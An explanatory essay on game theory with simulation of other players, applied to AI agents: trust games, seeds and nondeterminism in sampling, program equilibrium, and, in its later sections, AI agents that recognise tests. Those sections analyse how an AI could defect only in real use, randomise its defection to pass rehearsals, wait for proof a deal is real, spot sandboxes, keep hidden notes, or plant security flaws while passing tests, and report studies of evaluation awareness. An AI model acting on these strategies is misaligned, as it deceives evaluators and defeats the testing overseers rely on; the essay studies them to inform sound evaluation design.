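In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* gives the example of a guessing game in which both players pick a whole number from 1 to N. The simulator wins 1 from the other player if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. If N is 10, she wins one time in ten without simulating and loses 0.8 on average. If she can simulate at a cost of 0.5, she does so every time, matches the number, and keeps 0.5 after the fee, while the other player loses 1. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove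 that in any zero-sum game, whatever the cost, the option to simulate never makes the simulator worse off or the simulated player better off.

Simulation can also destroy a partnership that would have worked without it. In another of their games, one person proposes a joint business to another. If the second person agrees, each earns 100, and the second puts their share in an account with a four-letter password. The first person can then try to guess the password or leave the account alone. If the guess is correct, the first person gets 200 and the second gets −10. If it is wrong, the first person goes to prison and gets −999, while the second gets 123, with the extra 23 representing schadenfreude. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so the first person doesn't guess, and the partnership goes ahead.

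If the first person can simulate the second for less than 100, stealing becomes worthwhile, because it raises their payoff from 100 to 200. If the first person can decide to simulate after the second has agreed, the second never agrees and both get nothing. If the first person has to decide beforehand, the average value of the information must again equal its cost. Simulating is worth 100 when the second person agrees and nothing otherwise, so at a cost of c the second person agrees c% of the time. The first person then earns c on average and the second earns nothing. The first person therefore earns more as simulation gets more expensive, up to a cost of 100. Above that, stealing is no longer worthwhile and both earn 100.

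An accurate copy of an AI agent may have passwords and other secrets in its context. Bobble wants to show Alice that its AI is honest, but may not want to reveal everything a perfect simulation would.

### A cost in the middle

Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, study a player who can buy a chance of learning the other's move. In one of their games, the other player (the hider) hides in one of two places or stays out. If the buyer looks in the right place, she gets 4 and the hider gets −1. If she looks in the wrong place, she gets 0 and the hider gets 2. If the hider stays out, both get nothing. Without information, both choose a place at random, and on average the buyer gets 2 and the hider gets 0.5. If the buyer always knew the hiding place, the hider would stay out and both would get nothing.

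In the plotted version, paying x gives the buyer a probability of √(kx) of learning where the other player is hiding, so a higher k means she is more likely to find out for the same fee. As k rises from zero to 1/3, her payoff after the fee rises from 2 to about 2.33. At k = 1/3, she pays 1/3 for a one-in-three chance of learning the hiding place, and the other player's average payoff has fallen to zero. Above that value of k, the other player starts to stay out, and once k passes about 0.39, the buyer is worse off than with no information.

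In that game only the buyer gains from a middling price. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer construct a game in which both players need a middling price to gain anything. Alice can trust Bob or walk out. If she trusts him, Bob chooses between the password business and a guessing game with so many numbers that Alice almost certainly loses 150 to him. Without simulation, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. If simulation is free, Alice would win the guessing game or steal Bob's password, so Bob refuses to play and both again get nothing.

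At a cost of 101, simulating Bob isn't worth it just to steal the password, which gains Alice only 100. It is worth the fee if Bob chooses the guessing game, because it turns her loss of 150 into a gain of 150. In the resulting equilibrium, Alice simulates a quarter of the time and Bob almost always chooses the business. The payoffs imply that he chooses the guessing game about once in 200 times, although the paper gives once in 400. Alice earns about 99 and Bob about 75. If the cost fell to 99, stealing alone would justify the fee, and Bob's payoff would drop to zero.

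### Telling in advance whether simulation will help

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide from a game's payoffs whether simulation creates a new equilibrium at least as good for both players as every old one. A method that could do this quickly for every game would also quickly solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a quick method.

Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that gives the first player more than some amount x. They put that game inside a larger one in which the players first vote on whether to play it. Without simulation, both vote to play. With subsidised simulation, the second player votes against, and the first sees this and does the same. The first player then gets exactly x, and the second gets more than the inner game could ever give. Simulation therefore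 helps both players, in the sense of the theorem, only if no equilibrium of the inner game gives the first player more than x, so deciding whether simulation helps would also solve the original problem. Kovařík and colleagues later proved a similar result for simulation that reveals only the probability of each action.

This kind of hardness is about the worst case. If all the payoffs in the table differ and simulation costs little, a program can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the table. But a negotiation's table is enormous, because it needs a row or column for every possible plan. It also has many equal payoffs, because every way of failing to agree may leave the players with the same result. Even Alice's small game has ties, since walking out always pays nothing.

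### What the model assumes

Simulation in this model reveals the exact action the other player will take, even if that player chooses at random. Running a copy usually reveals only the probability of each action, and Kovařík and colleagues show that this kind of simulation does not help in a simple trust game like Alice's.

The model also lets Alice simulate Bobble but not the reverse. Young and Belmonte make the same assumption and see no straightforward way to drop it, because one player must decide before the other can learn the decision.

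Alice must also simulate the same AI that Bobble later deploys, and the AI must not be able to tell simulation from deployment. Even if Bobble shares the right code, the AI could detect the test and behave well only then. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators of advanced AI should plan for this danger.

A simulator in this model always plays a best response to what she sees, so she cannot commit to punishing an action if the punishment would also hurt her. In the commitment game, this assumption keeps her from getting the better outcome. If she could commit to playing Down whatever she saw, the other player would get 1 from Left and 0 from Right and would choose Left, and the simulator would get 2 again.

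## A simulated agent that rolls dice

When Alice simulated Bobble's AI, she learned exactly what it would do, including the result of any dice it rolled. Kovařík and colleagues call this pure-strategy simulation. In mixed-strategy simulation, she would learn only the probability of each action.

Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, and it picks each move at random a third of the time. If Alice can foresee the robot's draw by simulating it, she wins every round. If she learns only the odds, the simulation doesn't help her, because every reply wins as often as it loses. If Bob instead rolls the dice himself and sends a robot that plays only the move they picked, either kind of simulation lets Alice win, so randomness protects Bob only if the robot makes its random choice after Alice simulates it.

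### Why trust collapses

Kovařík and colleagues return to the trust game with slightly different payoffs. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a $40,000 profit. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Simulating the robot lowers Alice's payoff by 2. If this showed her the robot's exact action, the result would be much the same as with Bobble. Bob's robot would defect 2% of the time, Alice would simulate 80% of the time, and on average Alice would gain 17.6 and Bob 20.

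Suppose instead that Alice learns only how often the robot cooperates, and that Bob is about to send one that always does. If he sent one that cooperates 99% of the time, Alice would still trust it after simulating it, because she would expect to gain 18.8. Bob's average would rise from 20 to 20.8. Each further percentage point of defection raises Bob's average by another 0.8 and lowers Alice's by 1.2.

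At a cooperation rate of 85%, Alice expects to gain 2 from trusting the robot, which just covers her fee. Bob can lower the rate further, because Alice has already paid the fee when she decides whether to trust the robot. She will trust it as long as her expected return from that point is positive, which holds until the rate falls to 100/120, or about 83.3%. Above that rate, defecting more often never lowers Bob's payoff. If Alice simulates, she still trusts the robot. If she trusts it blindly, it robs her more often. If she walks out, Bob gets nothing either way.

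Alice can work this out too. Playing with a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time earns her nothing on average, so simulating it leaves her 2 worse off than walking out. Since she therefore never simulates, the robot does best by always defecting, so she walks out and both get nothing.

Even if simulation were free, Alice would only break even, while Bob would average 33.3. She would do better if she could commit to simulating every robot and refusing any that cooperates less than 95% of the time. Bob would then send a 95% robot, and she would earn 14 minus the fee. But she can't commit to this in the model, and she would still gain 8 from a robot that cooperates 90% of the time.

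### A smaller bet stops the slide

Kovařík and colleagues then give Alice a way to trust Bob, the robot, partially. For example, she could register the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. If Bob cooperates, each side gets 10, and if Bob defects, he takes only 25 from her. Bob cannot tell whether she has trusted him fully or partially.

| Robot cooperates | Full trust (Alice, Bob) | Partial trust (Alice, Bob) |
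|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20, 20 | 10, 10 |
| 95% | 14, 24 | 8.3, 10.8 |
| 88.2% | 5.9, 29.4 | 5.9, 11.8 |
| 85% | 2, 32 | 4.8, 12.3 |
| 83.3% | 0, 33.3 | 4.2, 12.5 |

If the robot cooperates more than 88.2% of the time, Alice does better by trusting it fully. Below that rate she switches to partial trust, and Bob's average falls from 29.4 to about 12, so he chooses 88.2%. (The paper prints 88.3%, but the payoffs give 75/85.) Bob can choose among infinitely many cooperation rates, but Kovařík and colleagues prove that he needs to consider only a finite number. In this game they are 0%, 71.4%, 88.2% and 100%, which are the two ends of the range and the points where Alice's best response changes.

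Bob still can't send the 88.2% robot every time, because Alice would then have no reason to pay for simulation. In equilibrium, he sends it 92% of the time and otherwise sends one that always defects. Alice simulates 31% of the time, and then fully trusts the first robot or walks out on the second. The rest of the time, she trusts partially without simulating. On average, Alice gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200, whereas both got nothing before.

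The share of defecting robots is the fee divided by 25, because Alice saves 25 when she catches one. So a lower simulation fee means fewer thefts, as it did with Bobble. If the fee rose above about $4,800, she would do better to walk out.

Partial trust works here because it halves Alice's possible gain but cuts her possible loss by three quarters. If it halved both, she would break even at the same 83.3% as with full trust, and Bob's slide would continue. The general theorem covers games in which Alice can choose among several levels of trust, at least one of which has a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust. It also requires Bob to value her full trust enough that he won't risk losing it.

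### When the agent answers after seeing the offer

If the robot could tell partial trust from full trust, Bob would have it always defect under partial trust and cooperate 83.3% of the time under full trust. Alice would then lose 25 with partial trust and break even with full trust, so the deal would collapse again.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, mixed-strategy simulation cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. The simulated player can pick the move it wants the simulator to make and respond as harshly as possible to all the others. It can then lower her payoff from that move to the amount she could guarantee herself whatever it did, which leaves her no reason to pay for simulation.

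The theorem's unfavorable result need not hold for a seller who rehearses offers, even though a buyer's agent answers after it reads the price. The theorem assumes that the responder never picks a response when another would be better for both sides, and ordinary haggling breaks that assumption. In the four-price example, a buyer who values the goods at 100 and refuses a price of 70 leaves both sides worse off than accepting it would.

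For take-it-or-leave-it offers with known values, a simpler argument gives the same result. The same example already has an equilibrium at a price of 100, which gives the seller the entire gain from trade. No outcome could give the seller more, so simulation can change the price but can't improve on every old equilibrium for both sides.

The theorem applies more directly when an agent can cheat after it has seen the offer. Suppose a supplier's agent reads each order and then ships either sound goods or faulty ones that cost less to make. A customer with a copy of the agent can measure how often it ships faulty goods. A supplier who expects this can raise the share of faulty shipments until the order is barely worth placing, so the customer won't recover the cost of running the copy.

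The model also leaves out private information, which is the main reason a seller would rehearse. The seller with four prices profited from rehearsing because it didn't know the acceptance rates beforehand and the buyer's owner hadn't chosen them with rehearsals in mind.

### Meeting places and passwords

Mixed-strategy simulation can also help when two people need to find each other as well as trust each other. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice and Bob can each go to one of two places or stay out. A player who stays out gets 1, and a player who goes to a place where the other doesn't turn up gets 0. If they meet, Alice decides whether to trust Bob. If she trusts him and he cooperates, each gets 20, but if he defects, she loses 99 and he gets 40. If she walks away instead, Bob loses 99, and Alice gets 9 at the first place or 10 at the second.

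Without simulation, Bob would defect if Alice trusted him, so she would walk away and he would lose 99. Both therefore stay out and get 1 each. With simulation, Bob can send a robot that cooperates about 91% of the time at the first place and 92% at the second, just often enough for Alice to prefer trusting it. Alice then averages 9 at the first place and 10 at the second, while Bob does slightly better at the first.

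Alice can learn something by simulating because she and Bob prefer different places. In equilibrium, Bob usually sends his robot to her favourite and occasionally to his own. At a fee of 1, the robot goes to his favourite one time in nine, and Alice averages about 8.9 and Bob about 21.7, compared with 1 each before. When the players only need to meet and trust isn't an issue, simulation can prevent the missed meetings that come from choosing at random, but it can't do better than agreeing on the best place.

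Randomizing can also protect secrets that a deal depends on. In the password game, the second person refused the partnership because a simulator could foresee the password. If the agent draws its password at random after the deal, mixed-strategy simulation shows only that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely, and the partnership can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues use this idea to build a game in which mixed-strategy simulation helps both players and pure-strategy simulation does not. For a language model, this protects only secrets it has not yet drawn, not those already in its context.

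Even where simulation helps, the original equilibria of the game without simulation remain. If Bob always sends the same robot, Alice already knows its odds in equilibrium and gains nothing by spending resources to learn them. She and Bob can therefore still end up with no deal, even in the partial-trust game. As with pure-strategy simulation, it is hard in general to tell whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium better than all the original ones. The problem is NP-hard whether "better" means better for both players, for one of them or for their total payoff. The proof combines a game in which simulation certainly leads to a good outcome with one in which it is hard to tell whether an equally good equilibrium already exists.

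### Seeds and temperature

A copy of a language model can provide either kind of simulation, depending on what the simulator knows about the sampling. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern programs for running models choose each token by a method called Gumbel-Max. The program adds random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. A random number generator produces the noise from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same noise.

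Someone who has the weights, context, settings and seed can predict the agent's draw, apart from small numerical errors. This is pure-strategy simulation. Without the seed, the simulator can only work out the odds of each possible draw, which is mixed-strategy simulation. The seed normally stays with whoever runs the agent, so a party that has only downloaded the model is usually doing mixed-strategy simulation.

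A seller can earn considerably more by knowing the seed. In the four-price example, the seller earned 16 on average by asking 70. Suppose a single draw each day determines the highest price the agent will accept. A seller who knew the seed could ask exactly that price and would earn 22 on average. If the goods are worth 100 to the buyer, the buyer's average gain also rises slightly, from 24 to 25.5. The buyer pays more on some days, but the seller loses only 5% of sales instead of 20%.

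Bob might also want Alice to know his robot's seed. In the trust game, he earns 20 if she can foresee the robot's exact action and nothing if she can learn only the odds. He could publish the seed in advance, or set the temperature to zero so that the model always takes its highest-scoring token. Alice would then need to know that the live robot uses those settings.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a way to check this afterwards. A verifier runs a trusted copy with the agreed seed and compares each token it chooses with the provider's. More than 98% of tokens match when the provider has followed the agreed settings. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the method reliably detected a wrong seed within a few thousand tokens.

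Predicting a reply in advance is harder than checking it, because the verifier starts each comparison from the provider's own earlier tokens, while a copy running on its own continues from any tokens it got wrong. If 2% of tokens differed independently, a 200-token reply would match in full only about 2% of the time, though the copy might still reach the same decision in different words.

Even a simulator who only wants the odds of each choice would badly misjudge them by running the agent at the wrong temperature. Suppose the agent's choice comes down to one token, and it cooperates five times in six at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds of cooperation rise from 5 to 1 to 25 to 1, so it defects once in 26 times. At zero it never defects. The agent's owner can make its choice random again at temperature zero by putting a random number in its private instructions and telling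 it to act on the number.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Models can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero even without such a trick. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that it had asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

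The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab found that this, and not random timing inside the processor, is the main reason that services give varying answers. The same batch would produce the same output every time, but a user can't control who else is using the server.

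The lab then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new version was slower. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the new version, or 42 after some improvement.

When a single request in a batch needs a repeatable answer, the whole batch has to use slower calculations. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% drop in throughput in this case. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why providers mostly keep repeatable inference for debugging and verification.

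In *Vosti* (September 2026), Qin, Du and colleagues tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. They varied the batch, how the software split the prompt, and whether it reused earlier work, then checked whether the model's scores matched to the last bit. Three of the four configurations matched every time on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test on Google's Gemma 3 4B. Their own program's scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved that they should, given some assumptions about the underlying software.

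That guarantee holds only for a fixed setup, including the hardware. To predict a buyer's exact answer, a seller would have to reproduce the buyer's setup as well as its weights, and the buyer's provider would have to run the model in a repeatable mode.

These numerical differences matter most when the agent is undecided. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times on four types of processor and tracked the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large changes occurred in probabilities between about 10% and 90%. A small change in a token's score moves a mid-range probability much more than one near 0% or 100%. Raising the score by 0.1 increases a 50% probability by about 2.5 percentage points, but a 99% probability by only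 about 0.1.

A buyer's agent that is almost certain to accept an offer is therefore easy to predict despite the noise. Bob's 88.2% robot is harder to predict because its rate is exactly where Alice switches from full to partial trust. Alice's estimate of that rate adds further error. With 100 rehearsals, the standard error is about three percentage points, and a robot exactly at the threshold would appear to fall short about half the time.

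If Alice acts on the measured rate, Bob has good reason to send a robot that cooperates somewhat more often than 88.2%. When she trusts it fully, each extra percentage point lowers his payoff by 0.8 and raises hers by 1.2, so a little uncertainty in the simulation could leave her better off. A fully rational Alice might not take her measurements at face value, though. If she knew that Bob only sent either one particular robot above the threshold or one that always defects, she could infer from 86 cooperations in 100 runs that she had the better robot, and she would trust it fully. Bob could then lower that robot's rate again. Kovařík and colleagues leave simulation by repeated sampling to future work.

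## A copy that can tell it is being tested

A rehearsal is useful only if the live agent behaves as its copy did. In the trust game, the live agent could behave differently because Bobble deploys a different agent from the one Alice inspected, or because the copy recognises the rehearsal and cooperates only then.

### A different agent after the inspection

Kovařík and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on AI testing, give the example of HP printers, which accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after a later firmware update. HP had programmed the new behaviour to start several months after the update, so testing the updated printer straight away would have revealed nothing wrong. The owner of an AI agent could do the same without changing the weights, by adding an instruction that takes effect on a certain date.

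If Bobble can freely change the AI after Alice inspects it, it will always switch to one that defects, and Alice should walk out. Suppose instead that she has inspected an AI that cooperates, and Bobble replaces it with a defecting one with probability s. Trusting the deployed AI earns her an average of $25,000 − $125,000s. After paying the $7,000 simulation fee, she comes out ahead only if s is below 14.4%.

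Alice could remove this risk by running the inspected file on her own machine, but most agents run on their owners' servers. She could also check the live agent's tokens against a trusted copy afterwards, as Karvonen and colleagues do, but by then the AI may have taken her savings. The check deters Bobble only if Alice can get the money back or somebody will punish the theft. Another option is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. That proof would have to cover the agent's instructions as well as its weights.

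### How many rehearsals catch a cheat

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected the test and switched to a low-emission mode. An AI that always recognised a rehearsal could likewise cooperate in every rehearsal, then take all $150,000 in the real deal, which is Alice's savings plus the profit. If it sometimes mistakes a rehearsal for the real deal, she can catch it by rehearsing often enough.

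This calculation extends the trust game and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose the AI has an independent probability a each time of judging correctly whether a deal is real, and defects only when it judges the deal real. Alice runs k rehearsals and trusts the AI only if it cooperates in all of them.

The AI passes a rehearsal when it correctly judges that it is being tested, so it passes all k rehearsals with probability a^k. In the real deal, it defects and earns 150 with probability a, and otherwise cooperates by mistake and earns 25. Its expected payoff is a^k × (150a + 25(1 − a)), compared with 25 if it always cooperates. An AI that can only guess (a = 0.5) would expect 43.75 with one rehearsal and 21.9 with two, so two are enough to make cooperating the better choice. It takes 17 rehearsals when a is 0.9 and 178 when a is 0.99.

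These numbers of rehearsals are too low to deter an AI that can defect less often. If a is 0.9 and Alice runs 17 rehearsals, an AI that defects in 35% of the deals it judges real will pass all 17 about 55% of the time. It earns about 35 on average, more than the 25 it would earn by being honest.

Suppose the AI defects in a share d of the deals it judges real. Its payoff in the real deal is 25(1 + 5ad), and its chance of passing all k rehearsals is (1 − (1 − a)d)^k. When d is small, defecting raises the payoff by a fraction of about 5ad and lowers the chance of passing by a fraction of about k(1 − a)d. Honesty is the best policy when the loss is at least as large as the gain, which requires at least 5a/(1 − a) rehearsals.

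| How often the AI judges correctly | Rehearsals needed if it always defects when it judges the deal real | Rehearsals needed if it can defect only sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 75% | 6 | 15 |
| 90% | 17 | 45 |
| 99% | 178 | 495 |

At Mistral's rental price for Large 4, running 495 rehearsals, each a single reply of 1,500 tokens, costs about $1.56. If each rehearsal instead took a programmer and $7,000, four would cost more than Alice could gain from the deal. She also has to commit to running them all, because if she expected the rehearsals to make the AI honest, she would be tempted to skip them, much as she is tempted to trust blindly in the trust game.

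### An AI that cannot tell

If an AI cannot tell a rehearsal from a real deal, it has to follow the same policy in both, so its behaviour in rehearsal is good evidence of what it will do in the real deal. Game theorists model this as imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets what it has already done or seen. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) gives the example of an AI agent that is tested in simulation and then has to act in the real world without knowing how it acted in the test. Language models fit this model well, since running one does not change its weights and the simulator can wipe the conversation.

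*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that a lone agent with perfect recall never gains by randomising, while one with imperfect recall might. Suppose Alice runs two rehearsals and the AI cannot tell them from the actual deal. If it always defects, she catches it and it earns nothing. If it always cooperates, it earns 25. Its best option is to defect 20% of the time. It then passes both rehearsals 64% of the time and averages 50 when it does, for an expected payoff of 32. Alice only breaks even by trusting such an AI, before counting the cost of rehearsing. The AI's best rate of defection falls to 10% with three rehearsals and to zero with five.

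In a larger example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times, then uses it 10,000 times if it finds no deliberate security flaws. The assistant may be misaligned, meaning here that it wants to plant such flaws but gains only from those in real use. If a misaligned assistant can't tell tests from real use, its best policy is to plant a flaw in about one task in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws on average in real use. Testing therefore catches most such AIs and limits the harm from the rest. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) describe the same two benefits in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, for someone who cannot punish an AI or restrict its options but can commit to a testing procedure and hide which tasks are real.

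Even so, passing every test is weaker evidence of alignment than it looks. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned. If a misaligned AI planted flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, passing 1,000 tests would cut the probability of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. If it chose its rate strategically, passing the same tests would cut the probability only to about 27%.

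An agent that saves notes outside the model can also undermine this approach, since it could record each rehearsal and consult the record later. *Conditional Recall* (2025) similarly notes that a program that promises to forget information could keep hidden copies of it unless technology such as secure hardware prevents this. Alice can delete any notes that the copy makes in her sandbox, but the copy may notice that the sandbox lacks connections to the outside world and realize that the deal isn't real.

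### Mistakes that repeat

The table assumes that the AI's mistakes are independent, but they probably depend on what it sees. If Alice's sandbox contains an account number that no real bank would issue, the AI may notice it in every rehearsal. Suppose the AI would recognise 90% of the sandboxes Alice might build, and that it reaches the same verdict each time it sees the same sandbox. Its chance of passing every rehearsal in one sandbox is then 90%, whether she runs one or a thousand. If it also recognises 90% of real deals, defecting earns it about 124 on average, and no number of rehearsals makes honesty more profitable. Alice would learn more by changing the amounts, wording, account details and tools between rehearsals, although the AI could still recognise the tests by a flaw common to all of them.

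The AI may also make one kind of error more often than the other. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that sometimes sees conclusive proof of whether it is in a test or a real deal, and otherwise sees nothing useful. If real deals often contain such proof, the AI may do best to cooperate until it sees proof that the deal is real. An AI that does this passes every test, so running more tests reveals nothing.

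In the trust game, suppose one real deal in ten includes proof that it is real, such as a bank transfer that the AI can confirm independently, and Alice cannot fake this proof in rehearsals. An AI that defects only when it sees the proof earns 37.5 on average, and Alice's expected gain falls from 25 to 12.5. If more than one real deal in five included the proof, she would do better to walk out, but she couldn't learn this from her rehearsals because the AI would cooperate in all of them. If instead rehearsals often contain signs that they are tests and real deals rarely do, an AI that sees no such sign can infer that the deal is probably real and defect. Alice may then catch it in a rehearsal without those signs.

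### How often current models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, reported that signs of test awareness in a model's reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases during one training run. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on Apollo's work, says that removing this awareness increased covert misbehaviour and adding it reduced it. In those experiments, the model looked better behaved than it was when it recognised a test.

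A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so another approach is to ask directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had twelve models sort transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score (AUROC) is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each closed developer's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The four open-weight models, the kind that a counterpart can download and copy, scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

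These scores give only a rough idea of the accuracy a in the table. If the models' ratings of tests and of real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, the scores correspond to judging a single transcript correctly about 69% to 81% of the time. Alice would then need between 12 and 21 independent rehearsals to make honesty the AI's best policy. When six of the models judged transcripts of real coding work, about half of their answers wrongly called it a test. The question itself may have made them suspicious, so the study is better evidence of how well models can recognise tests than of how often they do so unprompted.

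Developers' own figures for newer models are higher than Apollo's, though they measure different things. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card (a published report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A simulator would need to know both to correct for the effect. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

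Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how often six OpenAI models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six heeded them less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real cases.

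The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered more. It succeeded in 61% of runs where it guessed correctly and 23% of runs where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, telling models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose, rightly or wrongly, changed the results a lot. The tests only approximately matched the real cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

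Models also differ in how they react to the same cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, a simulator that had learned how one version reacts to being tested could easily be wrong about the next.

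### From safety tests to haggling

None of these studies measured bargaining. A seller's rehearsal may be harder to recognise than a safety test, because it contains an ordinary offer instead of a staged temptation. The seller can also send the copy exactly the messages it plans to send to the live agent. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes tests that replay real conversations with a new model, partly to stop the model from recognising them. A seller with records of earlier negotiations could replay them with the copy in much the same way.

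The buyer's private briefing and tools are harder to imitate. Infobae reports that a model can recognize even a replayed conversation as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

A buyer's agent also has a reason to behave unusually in a rehearsal. Unlike Bobble's AI, which tries to look trustworthy, it gains by looking stubborn, because the seller will use the results to set its price. A copy can refuse a good offer without losing a deal, as a live agent would. Rehearsal therefore avoids the problem of bluffing only while the copy acts as if its refusals had consequences.

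An agent might become more stubborn under observation without planning to. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* reports an experiment in which ten models, most of them open-weight, could either follow a rule or act on a value such as sympathy. Depending on the model, they followed the rule about 5 to 50 percentage points more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. A spending limit is also a rule, so a copy that suspects a test may keep to it more strictly than the live agent would.

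In the four-price example, the seller did best by asking 70, which 80% of copies accepted, for an expected profit of 16. Suppose the owner tells the agent to refuse anything above 60 whenever it suspects a rehearsal, and the copies spot three rehearsals in four. The seller then sees only 20% of copies accept 70 and 10% accept 80, so it asks 60, which 95% still accept. Its expected profit falls to 9.5, while a buyer who values the goods at 100 gains 38 on average instead of 24.

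The instruction can backfire if the seller knows about it. Suppose the live agent also mistakes one real offer in four for a rehearsal. It then accepts 70 in 60% of real deals, so the seller earns an average of 12 by asking 70, compared with 9.5 by asking 60. The buyer's average gain falls to 18, less than without the instruction, because the agent turns down good offers by mistake. A seller who meets the same agent often could discover the instruction's effect by comparing its rehearsals with its actual sales.

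## Two agents that simulate each other

Suppose Alice's agent decides what to do by running a copy of Bob's agent and imitating it, and Bob's agent does the same with a copy of hers. To reach a decision, the copy of Bob's agent has to run a copy of Alice's, which has to run another copy of Bob's, and so on without end, so neither agent ever acts.

Theorists study this problem with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program and then acts for its owner. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of such a game, so neither owner gains by switching programs. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a February 2026 interview by Filan, the game theorist Oesterheld describes a version in which each player can give the other $3 (cooperate) or keep $1 (defect). The table shows the payoffs in dollars,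 with Alice's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alice defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so without programs both defect and get $1.

The earliest papers on program games solve this with a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If Alice submits it, Bob's best response is to submit it too. But if Bob's code has even one extra space, the programs differ and both defect. Two firms that write their agents separately would almost never produce identical programs, so later work looks for programs that respond to what the other program does, whatever its code looks like.

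### Copying with a random stop

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* implements it in a few lines of Python.

If Alice and Bob both submit this program, each run in the chain has a chance ε of being the last. The chain reaches at least n nested runs with probability (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. At ε = 0.1, about 35% of chains reach ten nested runs and about one in 38,000 reaches a hundred. Summing these probabilities over n ≥ 1 gives the average number of nested runs, (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 at ε = 0.1. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program that started it copies that move, and so on up the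 chain until the real agents cooperate.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The deepest run corresponds to the first round.

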